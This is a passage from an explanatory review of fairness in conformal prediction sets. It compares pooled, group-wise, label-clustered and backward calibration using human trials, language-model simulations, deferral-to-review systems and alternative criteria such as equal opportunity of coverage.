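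The change in Bias in Bios was largely a reversal, though, from an advantage for men of 1.12 to an advantage for women of 1.33. Because maxROR doesn't reflect direction, it registers only a small disparity becoming larger. That increase is less than one standard error, because both figures depend on the same noisy control group. Group-wise calibration probably changed which group benefited more, but this task doesn't establish that it made the benefits more unequal.

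Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that some results are not significant, but argue that small groups are a normal feature of real data and that consistent results across three independent datasets make up for the weakness of each result on its own. Preregistration also strengthens their case, because they predicted the direction of the effect before they saw the data. This is a reasonable defence, but with only three tasks, all three comparisons would favour the hypothesis one time in eight if chance alone determined which arm had the higher maxROR.

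The comparison is also complicated because Cresswell and colleagues tuned the score's settings separately for each arm to make the sets small. On FACET, the penalty for additional labels was 0.17 in the pooled arm and 0.46 in the group-wise arm. Participants therefore saw the combined effect of different thresholds and a different score, and some of the disparity may come from the score.

### Is set size the cause?

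Cresswell and colleagues' proposed explanation is that equalising coverage makes set sizes less equal, and people then do better with the group that has smaller sets. Across all nine combinations of task and method, they compared disparate impact with several differences between the most and least improved groups. Disparate impact rose with the differences in set size and in how often a group received singletons, but had no apparent relation to the difference in coverage.

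They also looked at how often participants chose an answer from the set, and found no strong correlation there either. Unequal reliance on the sets therefore does not seem to have driven the disparities in this trial, which bears on Romano and colleagues' worry that people will trust predictions too much for a group with low coverage. But participants learned the right answer after every case, so they had a chance to notice when the sets were unreliable, which an admissions officer or a doctor would rarely have.

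Based on these correlations, Cresswell and colleagues recommend that developers equalise average set size or the frequency of singletons instead of coverage. No arm of the trial was designed to do either. They infer the recommendation from nine data points across only three tasks, and the three methods in each task share a control group. In every task, the group-wise arm had both the smallest coverage gap and the largest size gap, so it is hard to tell which gap was responsible.

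The published figures show how much depends on a single point. The correlation between the size gap and maxROR in the table above is about 0.66 across all nine combinations, but it drops to about 0.19 without the group-wise sets on FACET. (This is not quite the correlation that Cresswell and colleagues plotted, since they used disparate impact in percentage points and compared only the most and least improved groups.)

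In a direct counterexample from Bias in Bios, the average-k sets differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet maxROR was 1.34, about the same as with group-wise sets. The pooled sets had a similar size gap, 0.03 labels, but a maxROR of only 1.12. Both methods used one cut-off for everyone, so changing the score was enough to shift the benefit from men to women.

One possible reason is that average set size does not show which cases receive small sets or which labels the sets contain. Suppose two groups both average two labels per set. In one group every set has two labels, while in the other, half the sets have one label and half have three. If people benefit most from single-label sets, the second group could gain more.

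The RAVDESS results fit the explanation better. The average-k and pooled sets had size gaps of 0.12 and 0.07 labels, and maxROR was close to 1 for both, even though coverage differed by 3 or 4 percentage points. With group-wise sets, the size gap was 0.71 and maxROR was 1.28. The trial makes set size a plausible cause of unequal benefit, but testing the recommendation would require giving some participants sets of equal average size and comparing their results with those of the pooled and group-wise arms.

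### When unequal benefit is not unfair

Both measures count any difference in benefit as a disparity, including extra help for the group that needs it most. Suppose people working alone correctly diagnose 60% of older patients and 80% of younger ones. If prediction sets raise both figures to 85%, older patients gain 25 points and younger patients gain 5. Disparate impact is 20 points, although the sets have removed the original gap. If the sets instead add 3 points for both groups, disparate impact is zero, but the original 20-point gap remains.

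This objection has less force on FACET, where the extra help went to the group that was easiest for the model. According to Cresswell and colleagues, people and the model broadly agreed about which age groups were harder, so the sets tended to widen an existing gap. maxROR does not show which group received more help, and this matters in the other two tasks, where group-wise sets helped participants more with women than with men. Whether this was unfair to men or compensated for a disadvantage depends on how accurate unaided participants were for each group, which the odds ratios alone do not show.

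A developer who cares about results could report each group's final accuracy next to its gain. The two figures would also distinguish a group that gains little from one that the sets harm, which maxROR does not. Odds ratios of 1.5 for one group and 1.2 for another give a maxROR of 1.25, and both groups benefit. Odds ratios of 1.0 and 0.8 give the same maxROR, but the first group gains nothing and the second does worse than it would without the sets.

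### Would professionals respond in the same way?

Participants in the fairness trial were members of the public who earned an average of £9.75 an hour, including a penny for each correct answer. The tasks required fluent English but no training, and showing the photographs for only one second made them artificially difficult. Later experiments used language models instead of people, and they do not establish how doctors or recruiters would behave.

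Some evidence suggests that prediction sets can help professionals. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms with simulated AI advice. Doctors given a set of possible answers for each case made more accurate diagnoses than those given a single answer, especially in complex cases and when they had less than ten years of experience. Straitouri and colleagues cite another study, in which a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions improved physicians' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. Neither study compared pooled with group-wise calibration, so neither tests the effect of equalising coverage.

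That effect could depend heavily on the user's expertise. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two idealised users. An expert verifier always recognises the true label if it is in the set, so her accuracy equals coverage. A random guesser picks any label in the set with equal probability, so his accuracy also depends on the size of the set.

The earlier example with four labels and two equally large groups shows how differently these users respond. Pooled calibration gave the easy group 100% coverage and the hard group 80%, while group-wise calibration gave both 90% but much larger sets to the hard group. If labels enter the sets independently, and an empty set counts as an error, the users' accuracy is as follows:

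| User | Calibration | Accuracy, easy group | Accuracy, hard group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert verifier | Pooled | 100% | 80% |
| Expert verifier | Group-wise | 90% | 90% |
| Random guesser | Pooled | 37% | 30% |
| Random guesser | Group-wise | 79% | 27% |

Equalising coverage closes a 20-point gap for the verifier but widens a 7-point gap to 52 points for the guesser, mostly because the easy group's sets become much smaller. The guesser also becomes slightly less accurate for the hard group, since the extra wrong labels outweigh the extra coverage.

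Neither user is realistic. A perfect verifier would find the true label even in the full list, so she would need a prediction set only if the list were too long to check. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary people are far from perfect verifiers. When participants who were given conformal sets chose a wrong label for an undistorted photograph, the set contained the right one 60% of the time. A specialist choosing between a few familiar diagnoses might come closer to being a perfect verifier, and would then lose more from low coverage than from a long set.

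*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision-makers' goals and strategies as "murky". A hospital choosing between pooled and group-wise sets would need to know how its own doctors use them. If the doctors can reliably recognise the right diagnosis on a list, the results from online participants may lead the hospital to choose the wrong kind of set.

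## Evidence from simulated decision-makers and deferral rules

Cresswell and colleagues recommended equalising set size but did not test this in their human trial. Testing more methods on people is expensive, so Liu and colleagues gave prediction sets to language models instead and compared five ways of calibrating the sets. Other researchers have studied systems that send a case to a human reviewer whenever its set contains more than one label. In such systems, unequal set sizes mean some groups face review more often than others.

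### Language models in place of people

Three of the four tasks came from the human trial: FACET photographs, biographies and RAVDESS recordings. The fourth, ACSIncome, uses American census data to predict which of ten income brackets a person belongs to, with race as the protected attribute. In each task, a classifier produced the prediction sets, and a language model answered with and without them. Liu and colleagues used two small Qwen2.5 models for the photographs and census data, and two models from the GPT-4o family for the biographies and recordings. All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

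Each model answered every case four to eight times under each condition. The 60,000 answers about biographies cost $0.82, while participant payments in the earlier human trials came to about £1,500 for 30,000 to 42,500 answers.

Liu and colleagues measured unequal benefit with maxROR, but subtracted 1 and reported a percentage, so 0% means that every group benefited equally. For the two methods that people had also tried, they report:

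| Task | People, pooled | People, group-wise | Model, pooled | Model, group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Biographies | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| RAVDESS | 1% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Group-wise sets produced more unequal benefits in all three tasks, for both people and models, but the size of the effect differed. On biographies, switching to group-wise sets increased the disparity by 21 percentage points for people and about 1 for the model, while on RAVDESS the increase was 27 points for people and 69 for the model. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend language models as a cheap first test to help researchers decide which methods to try on people.

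The agreement on biographies is fragile. The regression behind these figures includes a term for how often the model chose an answer from the set. Without that term, the order reverses, with 27.4% for pooled sets and 9.9% for group-wise ones. Liu and colleagues cite the reversed order's conflict with the human trial as a reason for including the term, so the agreement is not an independent check. Odds ratios calculated directly from their published accuracies for women and men support the original order, giving about 7% for pooled sets and 9% for group-wise ones. But a difference of one or two points is tiny, and the reversed figures remain unexplained.

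On RAVDESS, the model was a poor substitute for a human listener. It chose the correct emotion out of eight 21% of the time without help and 44% of the time with pooled sets, while the classifier's best guess was right 70% of the time. Judging by the published set sizes, even picking a label at random from each pooled set would have been right more than half the time. The 79% therefore applies to a user who depended almost completely on the set and used it badly. The census task had a similar problem. The model was right 15% of the time alone and 20% with pooled sets, compared with 31% for the classifier.

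The photographs are a better test, because the model alone was about as accurate as the classifier. Their results also match the human results most closely. Group-wise sets raised the model's accuracy from 83.2% to 87.1% for younger people. For older people, they raised it only from 65.3% to 65.4%, while pooled sets raised it to 69.5%. However, only 91 of the test photographs show older people, and asking about each one eight times does not enlarge that sample.

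Only the RAVDESS prompt gives the coverage, while the others describe the set as a shorter list of answers that are more likely to be correct. In the census task, the prompt with a set includes the person's race, but the control prompt, as printed, does not. If Liu and colleagues used these exact prompts, the measured benefit combines the effect of the set with the effect of knowing the person's race.

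### Calibrating by label, by cluster of groups or by size

The method that Liu and colleagues favour is label-clustered calibration, which *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* introduced in 2023. It sets thresholds for types of label instead of types of person:

1. Set aside 30% of the calibration cases. For each label, collect the scores of the cases for which it is the true label, and summarise them by a few percentiles, from the 50th to the 90th.
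2. Sort labels with similar percentiles into K clusters.
3. Use the other 70% of cases to compute one threshold per cluster, from the cases whose true label belongs to it.
4. For a new case, keep each label whose score is at or below the threshold of that label's own cluster.

In the earlier example, the four labels have scores of 0.40, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95. If the first two labels are in a cluster with a threshold of 0.70 and the last two are in a cluster with a threshold of 0.92, the prediction set contains the first and third labels. The thresholds are the same for everyone, so the method does not need to know a person's protected group. It guarantees 90% coverage among cases whose true label is in a given cluster, but not within any protected group.

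Group-clustered calibration applies the same idea to protected groups, with one threshold for each cluster of groups with similar scores. Liu and colleagues used two clusters on biographies and RAVDESS, which had only two groups each. On those tasks the method was therefore group-wise calibration with less data for the thresholds and separately tuned scores.

The fifth method starts from set size. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Backward Conformal Prediction*, let the user fix a maximum size first and then work out what coverage is possible. A doctor might want no more than three diagnoses per patient, for example. For each candidate label y, the method divides the label's score by the average score, counting the new case as one of the n+1:

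E(y) = s(y) / [(s₁ + … + sₙ + s(y)) / (n+1)]

For the true label, this ratio averages exactly 1 under exchangeability. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity that averages 1 reaches 1/α or more with probability at most α. A set that keeps every label with a ratio below 1/α therefore has at least 1−α coverage. The method chooses the smallest α that keeps the set within the size limit.

Suppose the average score is 0.5, n is large, and four labels have scores of 0.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 4.0. Their ratios to the average are about 0.4, 1.2, 3 and 8. A limit of two labels means 1/α can be at most 3, so α is 1/3. With a limit of three labels, α falls to 1/8.

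Since α now varies from case to case, coverage is guaranteed only approximately to be at least one minus the average α. The approximation is good when α varies little. Gauthier and colleagues estimate the average α by treating each calibration case in turn as if it were new, and prove that under certain conditions the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The user can then decide whether the estimated coverage is high enough to rely on the sets.

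Liu and colleagues initially set the limit on set size near the average size of the pooled sets, then raised it until coverage reached 90%. The resulting sets were almost equal in size across groups, with a gap of at most 0.053 labels in any task. Their experiment is therefore close to the missing test of equalised set size, although models rather than people used the sets.

### Why label clusters might narrow the size gap

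Liu and colleagues support label clustering with an upper limit on Δ, the difference in average set size between groups a and b:

Δ ≤ max_k ε_k + (max_k μ_k − min_k μ_k) + |Σ_y P_b(y) (r_a(y) − r_b(y))|

Here r_a(y) and r_b(y) are the average set sizes for members of groups a and b whose true label is y. For group a, μ_k is the average set size among people whose true label is in cluster k, and ε_k is the difference between the largest and smallest r_a(y) in that cluster. P_b(y) is the share of group b with label y.

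Two groups can have different average set sizes because their members have different labels, as when more women than men work in a profession that is hard for the classifier to predict. The first two terms limit this effect. They measure how much set sizes vary between labels in the same cluster and between clusters. Set sizes can also differ between groups among people with the same label, and the third term measures this difference.

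According to Liu and colleagues, a moderate number of clusters keeps the total small. A single cluster makes the first term large because it combines easy and hard labels. Too many clusters make the second term large because rare labels then have too few calibration cases for a stable threshold.

But the inequality follows from the arithmetic of averages and holds for any prediction sets and any clustering. Suppose four equally common labels have average set sizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in group a. The first two terms are 3 and 0 with one cluster, 1 and 2 with two clusters ({1, 2} and {3, 4}), and 0 and 3 with four clusters, so they total 3 each time. Clustering can help only by changing the sets, and the inequality does not show that it improves them.

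Liu and colleagues also argue that shared thresholds keep the third term low, because separate thresholds add artificial differences between groups. This favours label clusters over group-wise calibration, but not over pooled calibration, which also uses a shared threshold.

The direct measurements are more persuasive. Across ten random splits of the biographies and of RAVDESS, the average size gap between women and men was smallest with two clusters and much larger with one cluster, which is pooled calibration. On RAVDESS, the third term was usually the largest, so most of the limit came from differences between women and men expressing the same emotion.

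Such differences can also persist under group-wise calibration. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao and colleagues found that coverage for women and men in the same profession still differed by up to 16.1 percentage points when each sex had its own threshold. Shifting the scores within each profession reduced the largest gap to 9.0 points and increased the average set size by only 0.012 labels.

### How the five methods compared

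The table shows the language model's accuracy on each task, followed by maxROR in brackets:

| Method | FACET | Biographies | RAVDESS | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sets | 74.0% | 79.0% | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Pooled | 76.9% (9.0%) | 80.7% (6.9%) | 44.3% (10.5%) | 20.4% (19.4%) |
| Group-wise | 77.1% (37.7%) | 81.0% (8.1%) | 44.6% (79.2%) | 14.9% (17.5%) |
| Label-clustered | 78.8% (13.5%) | 79.7% (1.6%) | 46.2% (12.1%) | 18.7% (7.2%) |
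| Group-clustered | 77.2% (14.5%) | 81.1% (12.5%) | 42.9% (110.3%) | 19.0% (23.1%) |
| Backward | 75.5% (8.5%) | 79.4% (0.3%) | 39.2% (17.0%) | 15.0% (19.7%) |

Backward prediction helped groups most equally on FACET and biographies, but it was the least helpful method on both. On biographies, it raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points for women and 0.44 for men. An aid that helped nobody would have a maxROR of 0%, so a low value is only desirable if the sets are also useful. Backward sets were larger than pooled ones on every task (3.50 labels against 2.62 on FACET, for example) and never contained just one label.

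On RAVDESS and ACSIncome, backward prediction had a higher maxROR than pooled calibration, even though its set sizes were more equal. On the other two tasks, nearly equal sizes went with nearly equal benefit, so the results give mixed support to Cresswell and colleagues' recommendation.

Label-clustered calibration had the lowest average maxROR across the four tasks, at 8.6%, compared with about 11% for both pooled calibration and backward prediction. Its maxROR was lower than that of pooled calibration on biographies and ACSIncome, but higher on FACET and RAVDESS. In an early abstract, Liu and colleagues claimed that label-clustered methods "consistently deliver superior substantive fairness". In the June 2026 text, they say only that these methods often provide a favourable balance between usefulness and fairness, which fits these figures better.

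The FACET results also show how maxROR can mislead. Compared with pooled sets, label-clustered sets made the model more accurate for all four age groups and narrowed the largest difference in final accuracy from 16.3 points to 14.5. But maxROR rated them less fair (13.5% against 9.0%) because they helped the groups less evenly. Group-wise sets were worse than pooled sets on both measures, and widened the difference in final accuracy to 21.7 points.

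The census task is the exception to the case against group-wise calibration, because group-wise sets had a lower maxROR than pooled sets (17.5% compared with 19.4%). But the group-wise sets averaged 7.16 of the ten brackets and barely helped anyone, and they widened the coverage gap from 3.2 points to 3.9. For white people, coverage fell from 90.5% to 89.3% while the average set grew from 5.4 brackets to 6.9, which a change of threshold alone could not cause. Liu and colleagues had tuned the score separately for each method, so differences in the score are a likely explanation. The task is therefore weak evidence for or against group-wise calibration.

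Many of the differences in the table are probably too small to interpret. Liu and colleagues used a single split into calibration and test data for each task, and estimated uncertainty by resampling the model's answers 1,000 times. On biographies, they report an average maxROR of 6.1% for label-clustered calibration over these resamples, with a standard error of 0.16 points. The original estimate was 1.6%, which is too far from 6.1% for 0.16 points to be its uncertainty. The 0.16 appears to be the standard error of the average over 1,000 resamples. If so, a single resample would typically vary by about 32 times as much, or 5 points. For pooled sets, it would vary by about 12 points on FACET and 35 on RAVDESS.

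Another indication comes from the two tasks with only two groups, where group-clustered calibration differed from group-wise calibration only in the amount of data and the tuning. Its maxROR was still 110% on RAVDESS, compared with 79% for group-wise calibration, and 12.5% on biographies, compared with 8.1%. Changing the language model had a larger effect. With Llama-3.2-3B on the biographies, maxROR was 50% for pooled sets, 66% for group-wise sets, and about 36% for both label-clustered and backward sets. Methods that calibrate by group were again the least fair, but the amount of unfairness depended mostly on which language model used the sets.

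### Which gap predicts unequal benefit?

Liu and colleagues plotted maxROR against the coverage gap and the size gap, with a separate line for each task. All four lines slope downwards for the coverage gap, so methods with more equal coverage tended to have more unequal benefit. Benefit tended to be more equal when set sizes were more equal, as all four lines slope upwards for the size gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise small size gaps, and that equalised coverage is "actively inequitable".

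Each gap's correlation with maxROR has the same sign on all four datasets, but its strength varies. Based on the published figures, the correlation for the size gap is 0.97 on RAVDESS, 0.93 on FACET and 0.80 on biographies, but only 0.03 on ACSIncome. For the coverage gap, the correlations in the same order are −0.73, −0.95, −0.69 and −0.68. Each correlation is based on five methods, two of which were nearly identical on RAVDESS and biographies.

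As in the human trial, the effects of the coverage gap and the set-size gap are hard to separate, because group-wise calibration narrowed the first and widened the second on the same three tasks. Coverage probably matters here mainly because equalising it changes set sizes. Taken at face value, the downward slopes would mean that a developer could make benefits more equal by making coverage less equal, which is implausible as a general rule.

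A further experiment on biographies varied only the number of label clusters. The size gap was smallest with two clusters, at 0.024 labels, while maxROR was smallest with six, at 0.5%. With ten clusters, the size gap was slightly larger than under pooled calibration (0.057 labels against 0.050), but maxROR was less than half as large (3.1% against 6.9%). Liu and colleagues therefore suggest using the size gap to shortlist a few options for the number of clusters, then choosing between them by their effect on decisions.

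Cresswell and Belbahri worked on both this study and the earlier human trial, and this study reuses the trial's measure and much of its data. It is therefore not an independent replication, though it adds new tasks and methods. Nobody has yet tested label-clustered or backward sets on people and compared the results between protected groups.

### When the set decides who gets reviewed

*The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (Tasar, 2025) studies systems in which the size of the prediction set determines who makes the decision. The system decides automatically if the set contains one label and defers the case to a human reviewer if it contains more than one.

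With two possible labels and no empty sets, every set contains either one label or two, so

average set size = 1 + deferral rate

If the system defers 30% of women and 20% of men, their prediction sets average 1.3 and 1.2 labels, so a gap of 0.1 labels in average set size is equivalent to a 10-percentage-point gap in the rate of human review.

The threshold determines which predicted probabilities lead to review. With the simplest score, a threshold of 0.7 includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3, so a loan application goes to review if its predicted probability of default is between 0.3 and 0.7. Raising one group's threshold to 0.8 widens the range to 0.2 to 0.8 for that group alone.

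Tasar compared pooled and group-wise calibration on six standard datasets, using five types of classifier and 100 random seeds. The protected attribute was race for COMPAS, being over or under 40 for Bank Marketing, and sex for the others. At 90% coverage, the gaps between groups were as follows:

| Dataset | Coverage gap, pooled | Coverage gap, group-wise | Deferral gap, pooled | Deferral gap, group-wise |
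|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.129 |
| ACS Income | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| COMPAS | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| German Credit | 0.035 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.247 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.077 |

Adult shows the trade-off most clearly. Group-wise calibration cut the coverage gap from 5.0 percentage points to 1.2, but widened the deferral gap, the difference in review rates, from 5.1 points to 12.9. The deferral gap grew on all six datasets, while the coverage gap fell on only two. On COMPAS, both gaps grew. Tasar reports that the coverage gap shrank by 26% on average and the deferral gap grew by 143%, but these figures do not match the plain averages of these rows, so the results for individual datasets are more reliable.

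Small samples explain much of the failure to equalise coverage. Tasar used 100 of German Credit's 1,000 applicants to set the thresholds and 200 for testing. If the two sexes make up about 70% and 30% of each sample, even a method that worked perfectly would show an average coverage gap of about 6 points by chance. Tasar found a gap of 5.7 points and recommends at least 50 calibration cases per group.

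Tasar also offers a theorem that coverage and deferral rates cannot both be equal when base rates differ, but the theorem needs further conditions. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another default on loans, and the classifier's probabilities in the second group mirror those in the first, with 0.8 in place of 0.2, for example. The true labels' scores then have the same distribution in both groups, so a single threshold gives equal coverage and equal deferral rates. As with set size, the conflict arises when the classifier is less certain about one group, which unequal base rates do not guarantee.

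With more than two labels, average set sizes can differ little between groups while review rates differ a lot. In the biographies task of Liu and colleagues, group-wise calibration produced a gap in average set size of less than half a label, but 65% of women and only 29% of men had singletons. If reviewers handled all the other cases, they would see 35% of women and 71% of men. Under pooled calibration, they would see 38% of women and 40% of men. Backward prediction produced no singletons, so it would equalise review rates by sending everybody to review.

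### Thresholds between pooled and group-wise

A developer who doesn't want either extreme can blend the two thresholds, a technique called shrinkage. For a group g, Tasar uses

q(g) = (1−γ) × pooled threshold + γ × group threshold

where γ runs from 0 (pooled) to 1 (group-wise). In the earlier example with an easy and a hard group, the pooled threshold was 0.80 and the separate ones were 0.45 and 0.90. With γ = 0.5, the thresholds become 0.625 and 0.85. Coverage is then 100% in the easy group and 85% in the hard one, and the sets average 2.125 and 3.10 labels. The coverage gap of 15 points is between the pooled gap of 20 and the group-wise gap of zero. The size gap of about 0.98 labels is likewise between 0.2 and 2.25.

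Tasar tried 21 values of γ, and none minimised both gaps. The deferral gap rose steadily with γ, while the coverage gap moved towards its group-wise value, so on COMPAS it also rose. As a rule of thumb, Tasar suggests values from 0.25 to 0.5 for developers with no strong preference.

Blending weakens the formal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* proves that blending a pooled threshold with separate thresholds for each label gives marginal coverage of at least 1−2α, or 80% when the target is 90%. The same reasoning works for protected groups. If a set misses the true label, that label's score is above the blended threshold, and so above at least one of the two original thresholds. The probability of exceeding each original threshold is at most α, so the probability of a miss is at most 2α. The paper constructs an artificial case with 81% coverage, which shows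 that the bound is nearly exact. The loss seems small in practice, as Tasar found average coverage within 0.3 points of 90% at every value of γ.

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) used shrinkage to deal with small groups. They predicted how 4,591 Americans had answered a survey question with five ordered options, and divided respondents into 12 groups by race and education. The smallest group had 32 calibration cases and the largest 355. They gave each group's own threshold a weight of n/(n+50), where n is the group's number of calibration cases, so the weights ranged from 0.39 to 0.88.

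Over 100 random splits with their best classifier, the average gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups was 13.5 points under pooled calibration, 14.7 under group-wise calibration and 13.3 with shrinkage. Sets averaged 3.240 labels under pooled calibration, 3.275 under group-wise calibration and 3.251 with shrinkage. Group-wise calibration made both coverage gaps and sets slightly larger, as on COMPAS. Shrinkage mostly reversed these increases but improved little on the pooled threshold.

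Most of the 13.5-point gap is noise from small test groups. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over all the splits, pooled coverage ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%. The lowest figure was for Black college graduates, who had 45 calibration cases. A separate threshold for this group raised its coverage to 92.5%, above the target, and added 0.44 labels to its average set. With shrinkage, the largest increase for any group was 0.16 labels.

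### Review as protection or burden

A higher rate of review helps a group if reviewers are more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases. If the system defers a share d of a group, and on those cases the classifier has accuracy m and the reviewers have accuracy h, review changes the group's overall accuracy by d × (h − m). On German Credit, group-wise calibration deferred 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other. If the classifier is right in 60% of deferred cases and reviewers in 90%, review adds 11.7 points of accuracy for the first group and 4.3 for the second. If reviewers are right in only 50%, review lowers the groups' accuracy by 3.9 and 1.4 points respectively.

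Review can also harm people even when it is accurate. Tasar notes that a deferred loan applicant may wait days or weeks and miss a promotional interest rate, a patient may wait longer for a specialist, and a job may be filled before the applicant receives an offer. People whose cases are deferred are also more exposed to any prejudice among reviewers. A deferral gap is therefore more worrying where delay is harmful or reviewers are unreliable, and less worrying where a wrong automatic decision would do serious harm and a careful reviewer can act quickly.

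Standard fairness measures can miss this effect because group-wise calibration changes the prediction sets but not the classifier's best guesses. Error rates calculated from those guesses are the same under either method, but error rates after review can differ. Tasar simulated reviewers who saw every deferred case and were right 90% of the time for both groups. The average gap in false negative rates was 5.5 points with pooled thresholds and 7.3 with group-wise ones, while the gap in false positive rates stayed at 2.5 points. Tasar describes these results as approximately unchanged, although the gap in false negative rates grew by a third. The results varied widely, so that increase may not be reliable.

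The simulated reviewers were right at a fixed rate, however easy or hard the case. Liu and colleagues object that such a simulation separates fairness from how well people use the prediction sets. Real reviewers might also be more accurate for one group than for another. When Tasar set the simulated reviewers' accuracy at 85% for one group and 95% for the other, the higher deferral rate under group-wise calibration made the gap in final accuracy up to 2.2 times as large.

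Deferral can harm the people it is meant to protect when there are too few reviewers. In another simulation, Tasar limited review capacity to 10% and had the system reject every deferred case that went unreviewed. Compared with unlimited review, this widened the accuracy gap between groups by 40% under pooled calibration and by 37% under group-wise calibration.

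## Other fairness criteria for prediction sets

Equalised coverage concerns how often sets contain the true label. Equalised set size, which Cresswell and colleagues recommended after their human trial, concerns how far the sets narrow the choice. Other proposals compare people who share a true label, limit how often particular labels appear in each group's sets, or compare a person with a hypothetical version of the same person from another group. None of these criteria measures the decisions people make with the sets or the consequences of those decisions.

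### Equal coverage among people with the same label

Suppose a disease affects 400 of 1,000 patients in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B. Prediction sets contain the true label for 900 patients in each group, so coverage is equal. It could still be very unequal among the sick:

| Group | Sick patients covered | Healthy patients covered | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 340 of 400 (85%) | 560 of 600 (93%) | 90% |
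| B | 25 of 50 (50%) | 875 of 950 (92%) | 90% |

A sick patient in group B is more than three times as likely as one in group A to receive a set that omits the disease. The overall rate hides this because so few people in group B are sick.

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* proposes comparing only people with the same true outcome. For every group a and label y, it requires

P(covered | a, y) = P(covered | y)

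and overall coverage of at least 1−α. Coverage may differ between labels but not between groups with the same label. This is still a criterion of reliability, and it does not guarantee that reliability is high for the people who need it most. Covering half of the sick patients in both groups would satisfy it, if enough healthy patients were covered to make up the average.

The criterion generally conflicts with equalised coverage, because a group's overall coverage is an average over its labels:

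coverage(a) = Σ_y P(y | a) × c(y)

The coverage for label y, c(y), is the same in both groups. If c(y) is 80% for the sick and 95% for the healthy, overall coverage is 89% in group A and about 94% in group B. With two labels and different rates of disease in the two groups, overall coverage can match only if c(y) is the same for both labels.

The paper states the conflict as a theorem for outcomes in general, but exceptions are possible with three or more labels. Suppose three labels have coverage of 100%, 90% and 80%. A group divided equally among all three has 90% coverage, and so does a group divided equally between the first and the third. Such coincidences are unlikely in practice, so the paper's phrase "generally incompatible" is about right.

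The paper's method is for numerical outcomes such as salaries:

1. Divide the range of outcomes into bins with equal numbers of calibration cases.
2. Choose a coverage rate for each bin so that the rates average 90%.
3. In each bin, compute the threshold that gives each group that rate.
4. For a new person, whose bin is unknown, build an interval with each bin's threshold in turn, keep the part that lies inside that bin, and join the parts together.

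An optimiser chooses the rates in step 2 to make the intervals as narrow as possible. A developer can also fix the rate for a bin that matters most, such as the lowest incomes. For a classifier, labels would take the place of bins.

In American census data on salaries, group-wise calibration gave men and women 90% coverage overall but covered only about 65% of men and 55% of women in the lowest-paid tenth. Across 20 bins, the gap between men and women averaged 5.0 percentage points. The new method reduced the gap to 3.1 points and narrowed the average interval from about $94,000 to about $92,000. Requiring the same high coverage in every bin, without separate thresholds for men and women, widened the average interval to $160,000.

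### Demographic parity for intervals

Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Conformalized Fairness via Quantile Regression*, apply it to both ends of a prediction interval. For every value t and every pair of groups a and b, the lower endpoint must satisfy

P(endpoint ≤ t | a) = P(endpoint ≤ t | b)

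and so must the upper endpoint. Their example is a study of the Spanish labour market, where women earned about 70% of what men earned on average and the gap was wider among high earners. Correcting only the average prediction would leave much of the gap at the top.

The method keeps each person's rank within their own group. If the upper endpoint for a woman is at the 70th percentile among women, the method averages the 70th percentiles of all groups, weighted by group size. Suppose this percentile is €40,000 for women and €50,000 for men, and the groups are equally large. A woman and a man at this rank then both receive an upper endpoint of €45,000. The method treats lower endpoints in the same way, and adjusts every interval by the same margin to reach 90% coverage overall.

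With a linear model on law school data, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions of lower endpoints fell from 0.39 to 0.02, while the average length stayed at 0.46. On community crime data, the same measure fell from 0.62 to 0.11, but the average length grew from 1.30 to 1.64.

If both endpoints have the same distribution in every group, the intervals also have the same average length. Demographic parity therefore equalises informativeness, as measured by length, but not reliability. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* tested the method on simulated data in which one group's outcomes were impossible to predict. Coverage was 71% for that group and 94% to 95% for the other two. On the medical survey that Romano and colleagues used, coverage was 88% for white people and 93% for non-white people, which fits their finding that errors were more spread out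 for white people.

Whether parity is desirable depends on how people will use the prediction. An employer setting salaries might reasonably want estimates that do not reproduce a historical pay gap. In predictions of Tay-Sachs disease, parity would remove information that doctors need.

### Limits on gaps, label by label

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, adapt several such criteria to classification and allow a small gap, c, instead of demanding exact equality. The developer lists the labels that matter, such as approval of a loan. For each listed label y and each pair of groups, the sets must satisfy

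|P(y in set | a, condition) − P(y in set | b, condition)| ≤ c

The formula expresses different criteria depending on its condition. With no condition, it expresses demographic parity, which requires the label y to appear about equally often in every group's sets. If the condition is that y is the true label, the formula limits violations of equal opportunity of coverage. If the condition is that y is not the true label, it limits differences between groups in how often y is wrongly included.

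The method starts from the pooled threshold. For each listed label, it searches for the lowest threshold, at or above the pooled one, that keeps the gap within c on the calibration data. Thresholds can only rise, so overall coverage remains at least 90%. Every group has the same thresholds, so the developer needs to know group membership for calibration but not for new cases. This is useful when, for example, lenders may not see an applicant's race.

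In the disease example, sets contain the disease for 85% of sick patients in group A and 50% in group B. A higher threshold for that label might raise these figures to 97% and 90%, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1. But more healthy patients' sets would then contain the disease.

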